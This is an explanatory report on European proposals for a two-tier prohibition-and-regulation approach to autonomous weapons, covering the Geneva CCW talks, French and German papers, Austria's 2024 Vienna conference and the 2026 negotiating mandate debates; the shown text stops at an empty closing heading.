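# European states' two-tier approach to autonomous weapons and the 2024 Vienna conference

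## What are autonomous weapons, and what law and talks already cover them?

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and they disagree about whether the existing law of war is enough to govern them. Since 2021 France and Germany have pressed for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna to press for a treaty with the same two parts. Both efforts are based on the idea that humans should keep control over the use of force, but it is less clear whether the law already requires this.

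### The weapons

The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, chooses each target and releases the missile. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may know the area it will search and the kind of object it will attack, such as radar stations along a stretch of coast, but not which one it will hit or when. A drone that only navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not select and strike targets on its own. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has only a token role. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which summarizes views that states submitted to the Secretary-General, reports that several states consider human input insufficient if it has no material effect on how the system selects or engages targets.

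Simple automated defences are harder to classify. For decades navies and armies have used guns and missile batteries that, once switched on, can detect and fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Many of these would meet the working definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention after activation. According to the United Nations summary, several states want to exclude some of these defences, arguing that they are defensive, follow deterministic rules (the same input always produces the same response) and have caused no legal controversy. The ICRC definition makes no exception on any of these grounds, since a defensive or deterministic weapon still selects targets. Excluding them is therefore a policy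 choice in favour of weapons that states already own and trust.

States had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons until 4 September 2026, when the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which they discuss these weapons, adopted a characterisation by consensus. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls the formula a mixed success. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated with the weapon. That would have excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without the data. "Operating together" is looser, and Sari argues that in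 a network of sensors and launchers it may be impossible to settle in advance which parts belong to the weapon. The GGE's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

States also disagree about the word "lethal", which the UN talks add to the name. In 2021, India, Israel and Russia insisted on it, while most delegations wanted to drop it because a weapon that only wounds people or destroys buildings can also break the law. A December 2025 draft from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), *Rolling text* (2025), proposed as a compromise that a system capable of killing would still count if its users employed it only to injure people or damage objects. Under the same draft, a system is not excluded merely because an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

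### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns three of its rules.

- **Distinction** obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
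- **Precautions in attack** oblige those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

None of these rules mentions autonomy or human control. They do require judgements, some of which depend on facts that can change between when a person activates a weapon and when it strikes. For example, a bus may pull up beside the radar station. One view is that only a human can judge whether the harm has become excessive. Another is that the commander need only limit the area, duration and types of target tightly enough to foresee the result. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS was closer to the second view. It would ban the use of these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires.

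Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own review, and no international body checks the result. Autonomy complicates these reviews because a software update can later change how a weapon picks its targets. The December 2025 draft therefore urged states to review significant modifications as well. Sari warns that the September 2026 characterisation, read literally, could extend the duty to sensors and data systems that are not themselves weapons but might contribute to an autonomous strike.

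The Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, supplements these specific rules. In cases that no treaty covers, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of principles derived from established custom, humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful on its own or only guides how other rules are interpreted.

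### The Convention and the Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from the early 1980s that now has 128 parties. The Convention is a framework, and the protocols attached to it each restrict a class of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Any party may propose a protocol on a class that the existing ones do not cover, and a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least eighteen, can have a conference convened to consider it. Review conferences, held every five years, can also consider such proposals. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent, and it binds only the states that accept it.

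A new protocol would be hard to adopt because the parties work by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. The GGE's latest mandate, set out in the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW's *Final report* (2025), also required the group to formulate its proposals and adopt its report by consensus. A government that dislikes a draft protocol could decline to join it, but consensus also lets that government stop everyone else from adopting it. States could instead negotiate outside the Convention, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, but they would have to accept that some major military powers may stay away.

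The discussions began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts and moved in 2017 to the GGE, which is open to all parties. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* reviews the 2021 talks for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. According to Bruun, the group has been divided from the start over whether the existing rules are clear enough or these weapons need new ones.

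The group's main early product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the Convention's parties endorsed in 2019. The states agreed that IHL applies fully to these weapons. They also agreed that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and that accountability calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. They accepted that human-machine interaction (the ways people direct, supervise or limit a system) may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure compliance with international law. The principles also cover weapon reviews.

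The principles are not binding, and they do not specify how much human control is required. The GGE tried to settle this in 2021. Most delegations wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those opposed, and Bruun reports that the term therefore did not become consensus language. The dispute was partly about substance, because "control" suggests a continuing ability to steer or stop the weapon, whereas a sound decision to launch it can satisfy "judgement", the main rival term.

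In their 2024 submissions to the Secretary-General, states listed several elements of human control: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings; the ability to limit targets, duration, area and scale; and the ability to change the mission or switch the system off. From that year the GGE, chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, worked through successive drafts of the rolling text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes this text as an outline of provisional rough consensus. The December 2025 version combined the two rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

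The September 2026 report contains elements for a possible "instrument", a term that could mean a treaty or something weaker. At the review conference that November, the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

### Treaty and custom

A rule on human control could come to bind states through either of international law's two main sources, treaties and custom. A treaty, such as a protocol, binds the states that consent to it. Customary international law is unwritten and binds states in general, including those that never signed anything on the subject. The main exception is the persistent objector, a state that openly opposed a rule while it was forming and has kept opposing it since. If custom already requires human control over force, the lack of a protocol matters much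 less.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explains how to determine whether a customary rule exists. The Commission is the UN's expert body for codifying international law, and its sixteen conclusions are not binding but give courts and governments practical guidance. Under the conclusions, a customary rule requires both a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. An investigator has to establish each element separately.

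Practice is mainly what states do, including military operations, legislation, court judgments, diplomatic acts and conduct in connection with treaties or UN resolutions. Statements and deliberate inaction can count as well as physical acts. To be general, the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any particular period. The Commission's commentary also gives importance to the states most involved in the activity, which for autonomous weapons would mean, above all, the states that develop and use them.

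*Opinio juris* is the belief that the law requires or permits a practice. Evidence of it includes public statements on behalf of a state, official publications such as military manuals, government legal opinions, diplomatic correspondence, court decisions and treaty provisions. A state's failure to react to what others do can also be evidence, if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A UN General Assembly resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but how states vote on it and explain their votes may help show what they accept as law.

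If every army kept an officer in charge of each strike, that would be strong evidence of practice. It would prove a customary rule only if the armies believed the law required it. Doing so because their software was unreliable, or because they thought it decent, would not be enough. Their motives are hard to observe from outside, so what governments say matters a great deal.

Those words are often ambiguous. The December 2025 draft stated that human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that these weapons comply with international law, which sounds like a consequence of existing duties. But the next paragraph listed the means of achieving it, such as limits on targets and area, as things states "should" do. A call for a treaty is also ambiguous, since a treaty can write down an existing rule, create a new one or do both. The ICRC (2026) wants a binding instrument that would support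 compliance with existing IHL and also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

Governments were already divided in 2021 over whether IHL requires human involvement. Austria and Brazil, along with the ICRC, argued that complying with IHL takes value judgements that nobody may delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks to machines might improve compliance. A government that declares that humans must control the use of force may therefore be describing a duty it believes it already has, which would make the declaration evidence of *opinio juris*, or it may be asking other states to help create that duty.

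## What did France and Germany propose in 2021, and how did the proposal change?

Before they proposed two tiers, France and Germany argued at the first meeting of the GGE, in November 2017, that a prohibition would be premature. They proposed a political declaration, a code of conduct that would bind states politically but not legally, and a committee of technical experts under the Convention. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a report on the session for a disarmament group that favours a treaty, recorded France's view that a lethal autonomous weapon is one that no human supervises after activation. France added that the term covered only future technology. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021), an earlier French paper had explicitly excluded supervised weapons. Under that definition, the declaration would not have covered any weapon that a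 soldier could supervise.

Japan called the 2017 paper persuasive, and Switzerland supported a declaration in principle. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons concludes its work for 2017* (2017) records that many other European states did too, and that some supporters of a ban would have accepted a declaration as an interim step. The United States did not want a declaration at that time. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 5*, China rejected both the declaration and the code, and Russia opposed any concrete result.

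Germany had domestic reasons to look for a middle position. The 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons "devoid of human control" and called for their worldwide proscription. But the government also wanted to build up its AI industry and stay aligned with France, which would not support a full ban. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »* quotes the arms control researcher Frank Sauer, who thought a declaration was a good first step but feared that some countries would try to make it the last. The German Greens and Left Party wanted a treaty, outside the Convention if necessary, and the Bundestag dismissed three of their bills in 2020. In *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020), Rubner defended the government's approach, arguing that states sign non-binding texts more readily and that a treaty without the main military powers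 would change little. His example was the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which has 110 parties but does not include the main states that make and use the weapons.

### The two papers of September 2021

The GGE's mandate ended in 2021, and governments spent the year drafting recommendations for the review conference that December. Two of the drafts, one by France alone and one by France and Germany, are dated 27 September 2021, although earlier versions had circulated since the summer.

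France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) first excluded remotely piloted systems, automated systems, non-lethal systems, and systems with autonomy only in low-level functions such as holding altitude. It then divided the remaining weapons into two groups.

- A **fully autonomous** lethal weapon can act without any human supervision or dependence on a command chain. It does so by setting its own objectives, or by modifying its initial programme or the framework of its mission without human validation.
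- A **partially autonomous** lethal weapon has decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets. The military command assesses the situation and, under its own responsibility, assigns the weapon tasks within a specific framework of action.

France wanted states to commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous weapons. It argued that these weapons could offer no lasting assurance of compliance with IHL and would break the guiding principles on human responsibility, human-machine interaction and accountability. France said partially autonomous weapons could bring military benefits, and that states should regulate them through national measures: legal reviews throughout the weapon's life, strict testing, training and a chain of responsibility. Humans would always set the rules of engagement and the mission's framework,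 and would "make critical decisions over the use of force".

The partially autonomous class was the main advance since 2017. It applied some rules to weapons that pick their own targets but remain under military command. These would include many of the supervised weapons that France had once left out.

France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) extended the commitment to cover the production and deployment of fully autonomous weapons, and described them more briefly as systems "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". Most of the text concerned the other weapons, over which states would retain "appropriate/sufficient human control". People would have to understand, according to their role, how the system works and how it is likely to interact with its surroundings. They would check its reliability and define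 its mission, including the objective, the types of target and the limits in time and space. They would also judge compliance with IHL themselves during an attack.

A second part of the joint paper listed measures for states to take at national level. During operations, a human would have to approve any substantial change to the mission's parameters. The system would have communication links, and operators could deactivate it if necessary, "unless technically not feasible". That exception matters because one military reason for autonomy is to keep a weapon working after an enemy has jammed its radio link, and a jammed weapon cannot receive an order to stop. The paper also brought back the 2017 committee of technical experts, now to monitor the technology.

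The two papers are not fully consistent. In France's definition, changing the mission framework without human validation is a mark of a fully autonomous weapon. In the joint paper, it is a risk to guard against with a deactivation or self-destruction mechanism. One way to reconcile them is to read the prohibition as covering weapons designed to change their mission framework, and the safeguard as covering weapons that do so because of a malfunction.

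Neither paper called for a treaty. Bruun lists France among the states that warned in 2021 against premature regulation.

### What the talks did with the idea

The GGE's chair in 2021, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, included the distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons in his own draft. Several delegations doubted that rules could be based on levels of autonomy. Dahlmann and Dickow, two researchers at a Berlin institute, had already explained the difficulty in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They wrote that robots are "neither under complete human control nor fully autonomous", and that software that filters data and suggests options to an operator further blurs the line. Bruun found that by the end of the year delegations seemed to be converging instead on rules about how armies use autonomous weapons, together with a ban on those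 that cannot comply with IHL.

None of this made it into an agreed text. In December 2021 India, Turkey and the United States considered the proposed political declaration too far-reaching, while Austria, Brazil and others wanted a more ambitious one. Russia opposed the chair's whole plan and asked only to renew the old mandate. The group agreed on a few paragraphs, and the chair issued the rest as a summary under his own responsibility. Sixteen states, including Germany but not France, then declared that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

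The talks went no better in 2022. The first session opened about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia objected to holding it, partly because sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. The new chair, Brazil's Flávio Damico, turned the session into an informal meeting. States also had a new proposal to discuss, a set of voluntary "principles and good practices" from Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

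France supported this US-led text at an online meeting in April, according to *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward* (Acheson, 2022). France thought states could adopt a code of conduct that year and then develop national measures from it. Ireland objected that states first had to agree on what to prohibit and regulate. France's position was consistent with its 2021 paper, in which the second tier consisted entirely of national measures. But a voluntary code would not have contained the commitment against fully autonomous weapons, so France's support for it suggests that in early 2022 France cared more about getting some result than about getting both tiers.

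Vincent Boulanin, reviewing the 2022 talks for the same Stockholm yearbook as Bruun, found growing agreement that a two-tier structure could be useful. Even the United States acknowledged that its good practices and a two-tier approach could coexist. But in July, Russia, Cuba and to some extent India criticised most of the chair's draft. The adopted report contained almost none of that draft and recommended only that discussion of the proposals "intensify" in 2023.

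### How the text changed in 2022 and 2024

The proposal had gained sponsors by 9 August, when Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden issued their *Working paper* (2022). It was the first paper in the series to use the phrase "two-tier approach". The seven states offered it as a possible structure for the GGE's recommendations, not as a complete package.

Much of the human-control language came directly from the Franco-German text, but the wording around it was stronger. States would now "outlaw" fully autonomous weapons. They would also recognise that weapons incapable of complying with international law are "de facto prohibited", and that those operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command are "unlawful". A later section considers whether these words describe existing law. The term "other lethal weapons systems featuring autonomy"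 replaced "partially autonomous". Human approval of changes and the ability to deactivate the system moved from the list of national measures to the conditions that states would commit to meeting whenever they developed or used a weapon. The new text kept the exception for technical infeasibility but dropped the committee of experts.

Norway (2024) presented the next version in March 2024 on behalf of itself, Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg. Only France, Germany and Norway had also sponsored the 2022 text. The Netherlands, another 2022 sponsor, was by then chairing the GGE. Luxembourg was a notable addition because in 2021 it had made a joint submission with Austria, Brazil and other states that wanted stricter limits. The coalition later grew much wider. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), a joint paper from November 2025, had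 44 states behind it, including France, Germany, Austria and every other sponsor of the 2022 and 2024 texts except the Netherlands.

France attached elements based on the March paper to its submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024). They begin with a definition that the earlier texts lacked, the familiar one of a weapon that finds and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. The future instrument should then prohibit four classes of such weapons:

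- those that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants and combatants *hors de combat* (people out of the fight because they are wounded, captured or surrendering);
- those whose effects users cannot limit, anticipate and control as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use;
- those operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command;
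- those of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

The third class is the earlier category of "fully autonomous" weapons, using France's 2021 definition. The other three classes depend on what the weapon does to people and whether it can distinguish between them, which is how many delegations had wanted to draw the line in 2021.

For all other autonomous weapons, the 2024 elements require states to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation. They also require tests of how the weapon will perform in the expected circumstances, and safeguards against bias, unintended attacks and loss of control. Humans must still approve substantial changes to a mission, but the elements no longer mention communication links or an operator's ability to deactivate the weapon. The wording is also softer, since the 2024 instrument would "call on" states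 to take the necessary measures, whereas in 2022 they would "commit" to developing such weapons only under certain conditions.

The proposed legal form moved closer to binding law. Norway wanted the GGE to draft elements "apt for inclusion in a binding instrument", and France declared its support for negotiating an additional protocol to the Convention. This was a clear change for France, which had called a prohibition premature in 2017 and supported a code of conduct in 2022. France also revived the expert committee as its own proposal.

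### One weapon under both tests

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one to patrol twenty kilometres of coast for two hours and attack air-defence radars. It cannot leave the area, extend the time or choose another type of target.

Under the 2021 papers this munition is partially autonomous. It selects and attacks targets by itself, but it does not set its own objectives, and a human has fixed the mission as the joint paper proposes. States would have to review and test it, train its operators and, where feasible, give them the means to call it off. But France excluded "automated" systems without defining them, and a munition that matches signals against a stored list of radars might count as automated. According to Stop Killer Robots, the British government has used the word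 for systems that follow predefined rules in response to their sensors. On that reading, the munition would fall outside both tiers.

The 2024 definition describes the munition almost exactly, but it still excludes automated systems. If the munition is covered, it most naturally belongs among the regulated weapons, because radars give off distinctive signals and the limits on area and time help the commander foresee the effects. But if the radars stood beside a busy road, the commander might be unable to anticipate who would be there when the munition dived, and using it there could fall into the second prohibited class. Read literally, the first prohibited class would also cover the munition wherever it was used, because a sensor that recognises only radars cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier. The sponsors can hardly have meant this, and their instruction to assess each weapon in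 light of its "intended tasks and types of targets" supports a narrower reading.

Suppose the commander changes the target from radars to people but keeps the same area and the same two hours. Under the 2021 papers, the weapon stays in the regulated tier because it remains under human command, which was the test. The commander must define the type of target, but neither paper rules out people as a type. IHL still applies, so the attack may be unlawful.

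Under the 2024 elements, the same munition would probably be prohibited. If its software looks for human shapes, body heat or rifles, it cannot tell whether a fighter is surrendering, and it may mistake an armed farmer for a fighter. That puts it in the prohibited class, and narrowing the search area does not help, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded anywhere. A munition that could reliably make these distinctions would return to the regulated tier. So whether the 2024 text allows a weapon to attack people depends on how well it performs, and the text does not ban such attacks outright. This fits France's position in 2021, when, as Bruun notes, it joined the Netherlands and Switzerland in arguing that an ICRC proposal to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects was not legally feasible.

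### Would the prohibition stop anything?

Critics replied that no army would want the weapons that the 2021 papers prohibited. Moyes (2021), in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, made this argument for the NGO Article 36 shortly before the two papers appeared in their final form. He found it implausible that anyone would deliberately develop a weapon outside all human control. Someone has to activate a weapon, and activation already brings it into some command structure, so the prohibition would cover only weapons that act before anybody uses them. A weapon whose behaviour nobody understands would escape the prohibition as long as a commander launched it. Moyes proposed judging a weapon by whether its user can understand it, rely on it, and limit it in space and time well enough to make a legal judgement about the attack.

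Human Rights Watch (2021) and a group of ten states, including Argentina and the Philippines, also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Austria later pressed for a wider prohibition than the one France and Germany proposed.

Moyes's objection is very strong against the joint paper's wording but weaker against France's own definition. Suppose the munition over the coast finds no radars and has been designed to extend its search ten kilometres inland, or to start attacking trucks. An army might want such a weapon, and it would have modified its mission framework without human validation. But it is uncertain whether this would make it fully autonomous. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*, on which France based its paper, states that an autonomous system "does not define its own rules". Humans write the software,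 including any rule that lets the system disregard other rules. On this view, the extra ten kilometres were part of the initial programme, and the prohibition again covers almost no weapons.

France answered in its own *Working Paper* (2024), submitted that November. It still wanted to ban weapons that act without any form of human subordination. It argued that other autonomous weapons raise problems "of a different nature", which call for national measures and not a ban. It also defended the choice of forum, arguing that only the Convention can produce measures that the states likely to build these weapons will accept and carry out. It added that autonomy could make attacks more precise and protect soldiers. The argument about forum has some force, but it depends on a modest text winning over the main military powers. That did not happen in 2021 and 2022, when Russia blocked the modest version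 too.

The 2024 elements meet the first half of the objection reasonably well. An army might build a munition that targets people by their shape, and the elements would prohibit it even with a commander fully in charge of it. The class of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and control also comes close to the test Moyes proposed. But the improvement is smaller than it looks, because IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons and those that cause unnecessary suffering, whether or not they are autonomous.

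The 2024 elements do much less about the national measures. The limits on targets, time and area are more specific than in 2021, and a protocol could give them legal weight. But each state would still review its own weapons and decide for itself whether a munition can recognise surrender. Acheson had warned in 2022 that, without common rules, states would implement such measures however they saw fit. At the same meeting, Argentina said that countries that buy weapons are less able to examine them than those that make them. The elements offer these buyers only a consultation mechanism and voluntary exchanges of good practice.

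## What did the Vienna conference of 2024 achieve, and what followed?

Austria held its conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. In March, France, Germany and five other states had presented their revised two-tier approach to the GGE in Geneva. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* describes the meeting as an opportunity to advance the debate outside the Convention, whose talks were in "political deadlock". Austria did not ask participants to negotiate a text, so no delegation could block one. The 144 states that sent delegates outnumbered the Convention's parties, and the conference therefore reached governments with no vote in Geneva.

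More than a thousand people attended the conference, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The foreign ministers of Austria, Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke, as did the UN's disarmament chief and the president of the ICRC, and Pope Francis sent a message. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone had already hosted regional conferences on autonomous weapons. On 17 April, all parties in Austria's parliament had backed a motion urging the government to keep working for a treaty.

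The participants disagreed about where to negotiate. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, reported that most seemed to favour leaving the Convention and pursuing a treaty, preferably through the UN General Assembly. Klare lists Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland among them. Italy and the United Kingdom, along with Australia, Canada, Japan, Turkey and the United States, considered the Convention the most appropriate forum.

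Germany's place on the first list is doubtful. Klare describes these states as wanting a treaty and wanting to negotiate it outside the Convention, but Germany may have wanted only the treaty. It had co-sponsored the March proposal to the GGE. In September 2026 its delegate called the Convention "the right place to address these issues", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Brazil and South Africa, which are also on Klare's first list, defended the Convention at the same meeting. Either several governments changed their minds after Vienna or the list overstates how many wanted to negotiate outside the Convention.

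### The chair's summary

The conference's only formal product was a summary by its chair, the Austrian foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg. It was the host's own account of the meeting. The delegations did not negotiate it, and attending did not commit them to it.

Schallenberg found a "strong convergence" on a two-tier approach, under which states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in accordance with international law or that are ethically unacceptable" and appropriately regulate all the others. The ethical ground matters because the French and German papers had no such test. Their 2024 elements prohibit a weapon because of how it performs, what injuries it causes or whether it has escaped human command. Schallenberg's formula could also prohibit a weapon that meets every rule of IHL.

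In the summary, Austria also affirmed a commitment to work for an international legal instrument. The summary treats human control, accountability and compliance with international law as the fundamental challenges, and it records ethical concerns about human dignity and the requirements of public conscience. These statements do not specify how much control is enough or whether a machine may ever select a person as a target. Austria's 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General gives the fullest account of human control and the targeting of people.

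### Austria's two tiers

Austria gave its own answers in the same submission. It proposed to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- those whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or sufficiently control;
- those that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience.

All other autonomous weapons would be subject to rules that ensure "meaningful human control", for which Austria set three conditions. Users must understand how the weapon functions, adequately assess the context in which they could use it and, in light of both, set any necessary limits on duration, area, types of target and number of engagements. The operator must also be able to judge the foreseeable effects legally and morally.

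Austria would regulate the loitering munition over the coast much as France and Germany would if it attacks radars and its users can explain and predict its effects. If it attacks people, the French and German elements would regulate rather than prohibit it as long as it reliably recognises surrender, but Austria's second prohibition could still rule it out.

How much the two proposals differ depends on the phrase "in a manner" in Austria's wording. If any selection of a human target by a machine violates dignity, the wording could amount to the full ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. It could also allow some ways of selecting people, but then somebody has to decide which, and Austria offered no test. A commander can check whether a sensor distinguishes a soldier from a farmer, but it is much less clear how anyone would check whether it respects the soldier's dignity.

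Austria's conditions for control are closer to the French and German ones. Both sides want users to understand the weapon and limit its targets, area and time. Austria's limit on the number of engagements adds little for a munition that can strike only once, but it would matter for a launcher that holds fifty of them.

France and Austria differed more over oversight. France left the second tier mainly to national measures. Austria wanted an international framework with regular reviews of how states carry out both the prohibitions and the regulations, although it did not specify who would conduct the reviews. Austria's proposal at least addresses the objection that each government would be the only judge of its own weapons.

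Austria also wanted the rules to cover more than war. It expected police forces and armed groups to acquire these weapons, so it wanted the framework to include human rights law and international criminal law. The Convention applies to armed conflict, so a protocol to it would be poorly suited to rules on policing. Austria probably gave up some of that scope, at least for a first treaty, when it later accepted the Convention as the forum.

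### The General Assembly votes

Austria submitted the chair's summary to the Secretary-General, who was collecting states' views at the General Assembly's request. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block action. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
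|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the GGE's elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | An advance to negotiations on an instrument |

The conference cannot have created the majority for the resolutions, which already existed six months before Vienna and has hardly changed since. The resolutions became more demanding each year without losing much support. The main loss was the United States, which voted for the first two and against the next two. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the other opponents on 29 October 2026 as Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

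Even the 2026 resolution left the talks in Geneva and called on the Convention's parties to negotiate an "instrument", without insisting on a treaty.

### A majority in Geneva

Support for negotiations grew inside the Convention as well. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 states that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to negotiate within the Convention. By November the statement had become the working paper of 44 states that France, Germany and Austria all supported. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's research team, Automated Decision Research, records the support that followed. In March 2026, 26 more countries took the same position, many through a statement by the African Group. An updated joint statement in September had 47 sponsors. By then 76 states, individually or through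 group statements, supported negotiations on the basis of the text, and 70 of them were parties to the Convention, a majority of its 128 parties.

The states had agreed to negotiate "an instrument", and Automated Decision Research notes that some of them had not explicitly supported a legal one. That probably helps explain how France and Austria could sign the same statement. Support for a legally binding instrument was also weaker among the countries that spoke most often. Of the 26 most frequent speakers in March 2026, thirteen supported one, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

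Little of this can be traced to the Vienna conference. The text that the 42 states endorsed came from the GGE. The two-tier idea had been spreading in Geneva since 2022, and Austria itself credited the GGE with building a common understanding of the need for this approach. France and Germany had moved towards a binding instrument before the conference.

The Vienna conference showed that a very large group of states would discuss a treaty without waiting for Russia's consent. This may have put useful pressure on the Convention. In September 2026 Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive", and India and South Korea warned against fragmenting the talks. States that fear a rival process have a reason to let the existing one produce a result. But the General Assembly had already created the possibility of a rival process in 2023, and nobody has shown that Vienna changed any government's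 position. The conference's clearest contribution was to link the two-tier approach to a public call for a treaty, with an ethical ground for prohibition that the French and German papers lacked.

### What European governments wanted in 2026

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and the Convention's parties met the following week to prepare for the review conference. The main question was what the next mandate should be. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper of options, one of which was to continue the existing talks.

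Austria opposed that option. Its delegate said that a few delegations had weakened the GGE's text at the last minute and another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the remaining issues. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Switzerland also wanted a legally binding instrument and rejected "more of the same", but it was open to combining legally binding and politically binding elements.

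France thought the new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", and offered to work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany looked forward to work on a "meaningful instrument" and did not mention its legal form. Spain wanted the best possible mandate within the Convention. Britain asked for a mandate that built on the GGE's results and could "command broad support", without mentioning negotiations or a treaty.

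Accounts differ on whether Britain, France and Germany favoured a non-binding text or only declined to fix the legal form in advance. The September statements fit the second account better, since none of the three asked for a non-binding text. Further evidence is that France had declared its support for a protocol in 2024 and that both France and Germany had sponsored the 44-state paper. Britain's position is less clear. It had proposed voluntary principles with the United States in 2022, and Klare listed it in 2024 among the states that preferred voluntary constraints, so it may have objected to a treaty without saying so. The decisive sessions in November were closed, and any of the three could have taken a different position there.

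Other European states were more definite. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a formal proposal that Austria, Belgium and Ireland made in October with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Under the proposal, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year. Norway asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Belgium had co-written the neutral list of options before choosing the most ambitious course. France and Germany did not join the seven.

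Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions" and thought each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States proposed a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical issues and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Giving experts more time is reasonable on a technical subject, but it also postpones any decision about binding rules.

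### The November 2026 mandate

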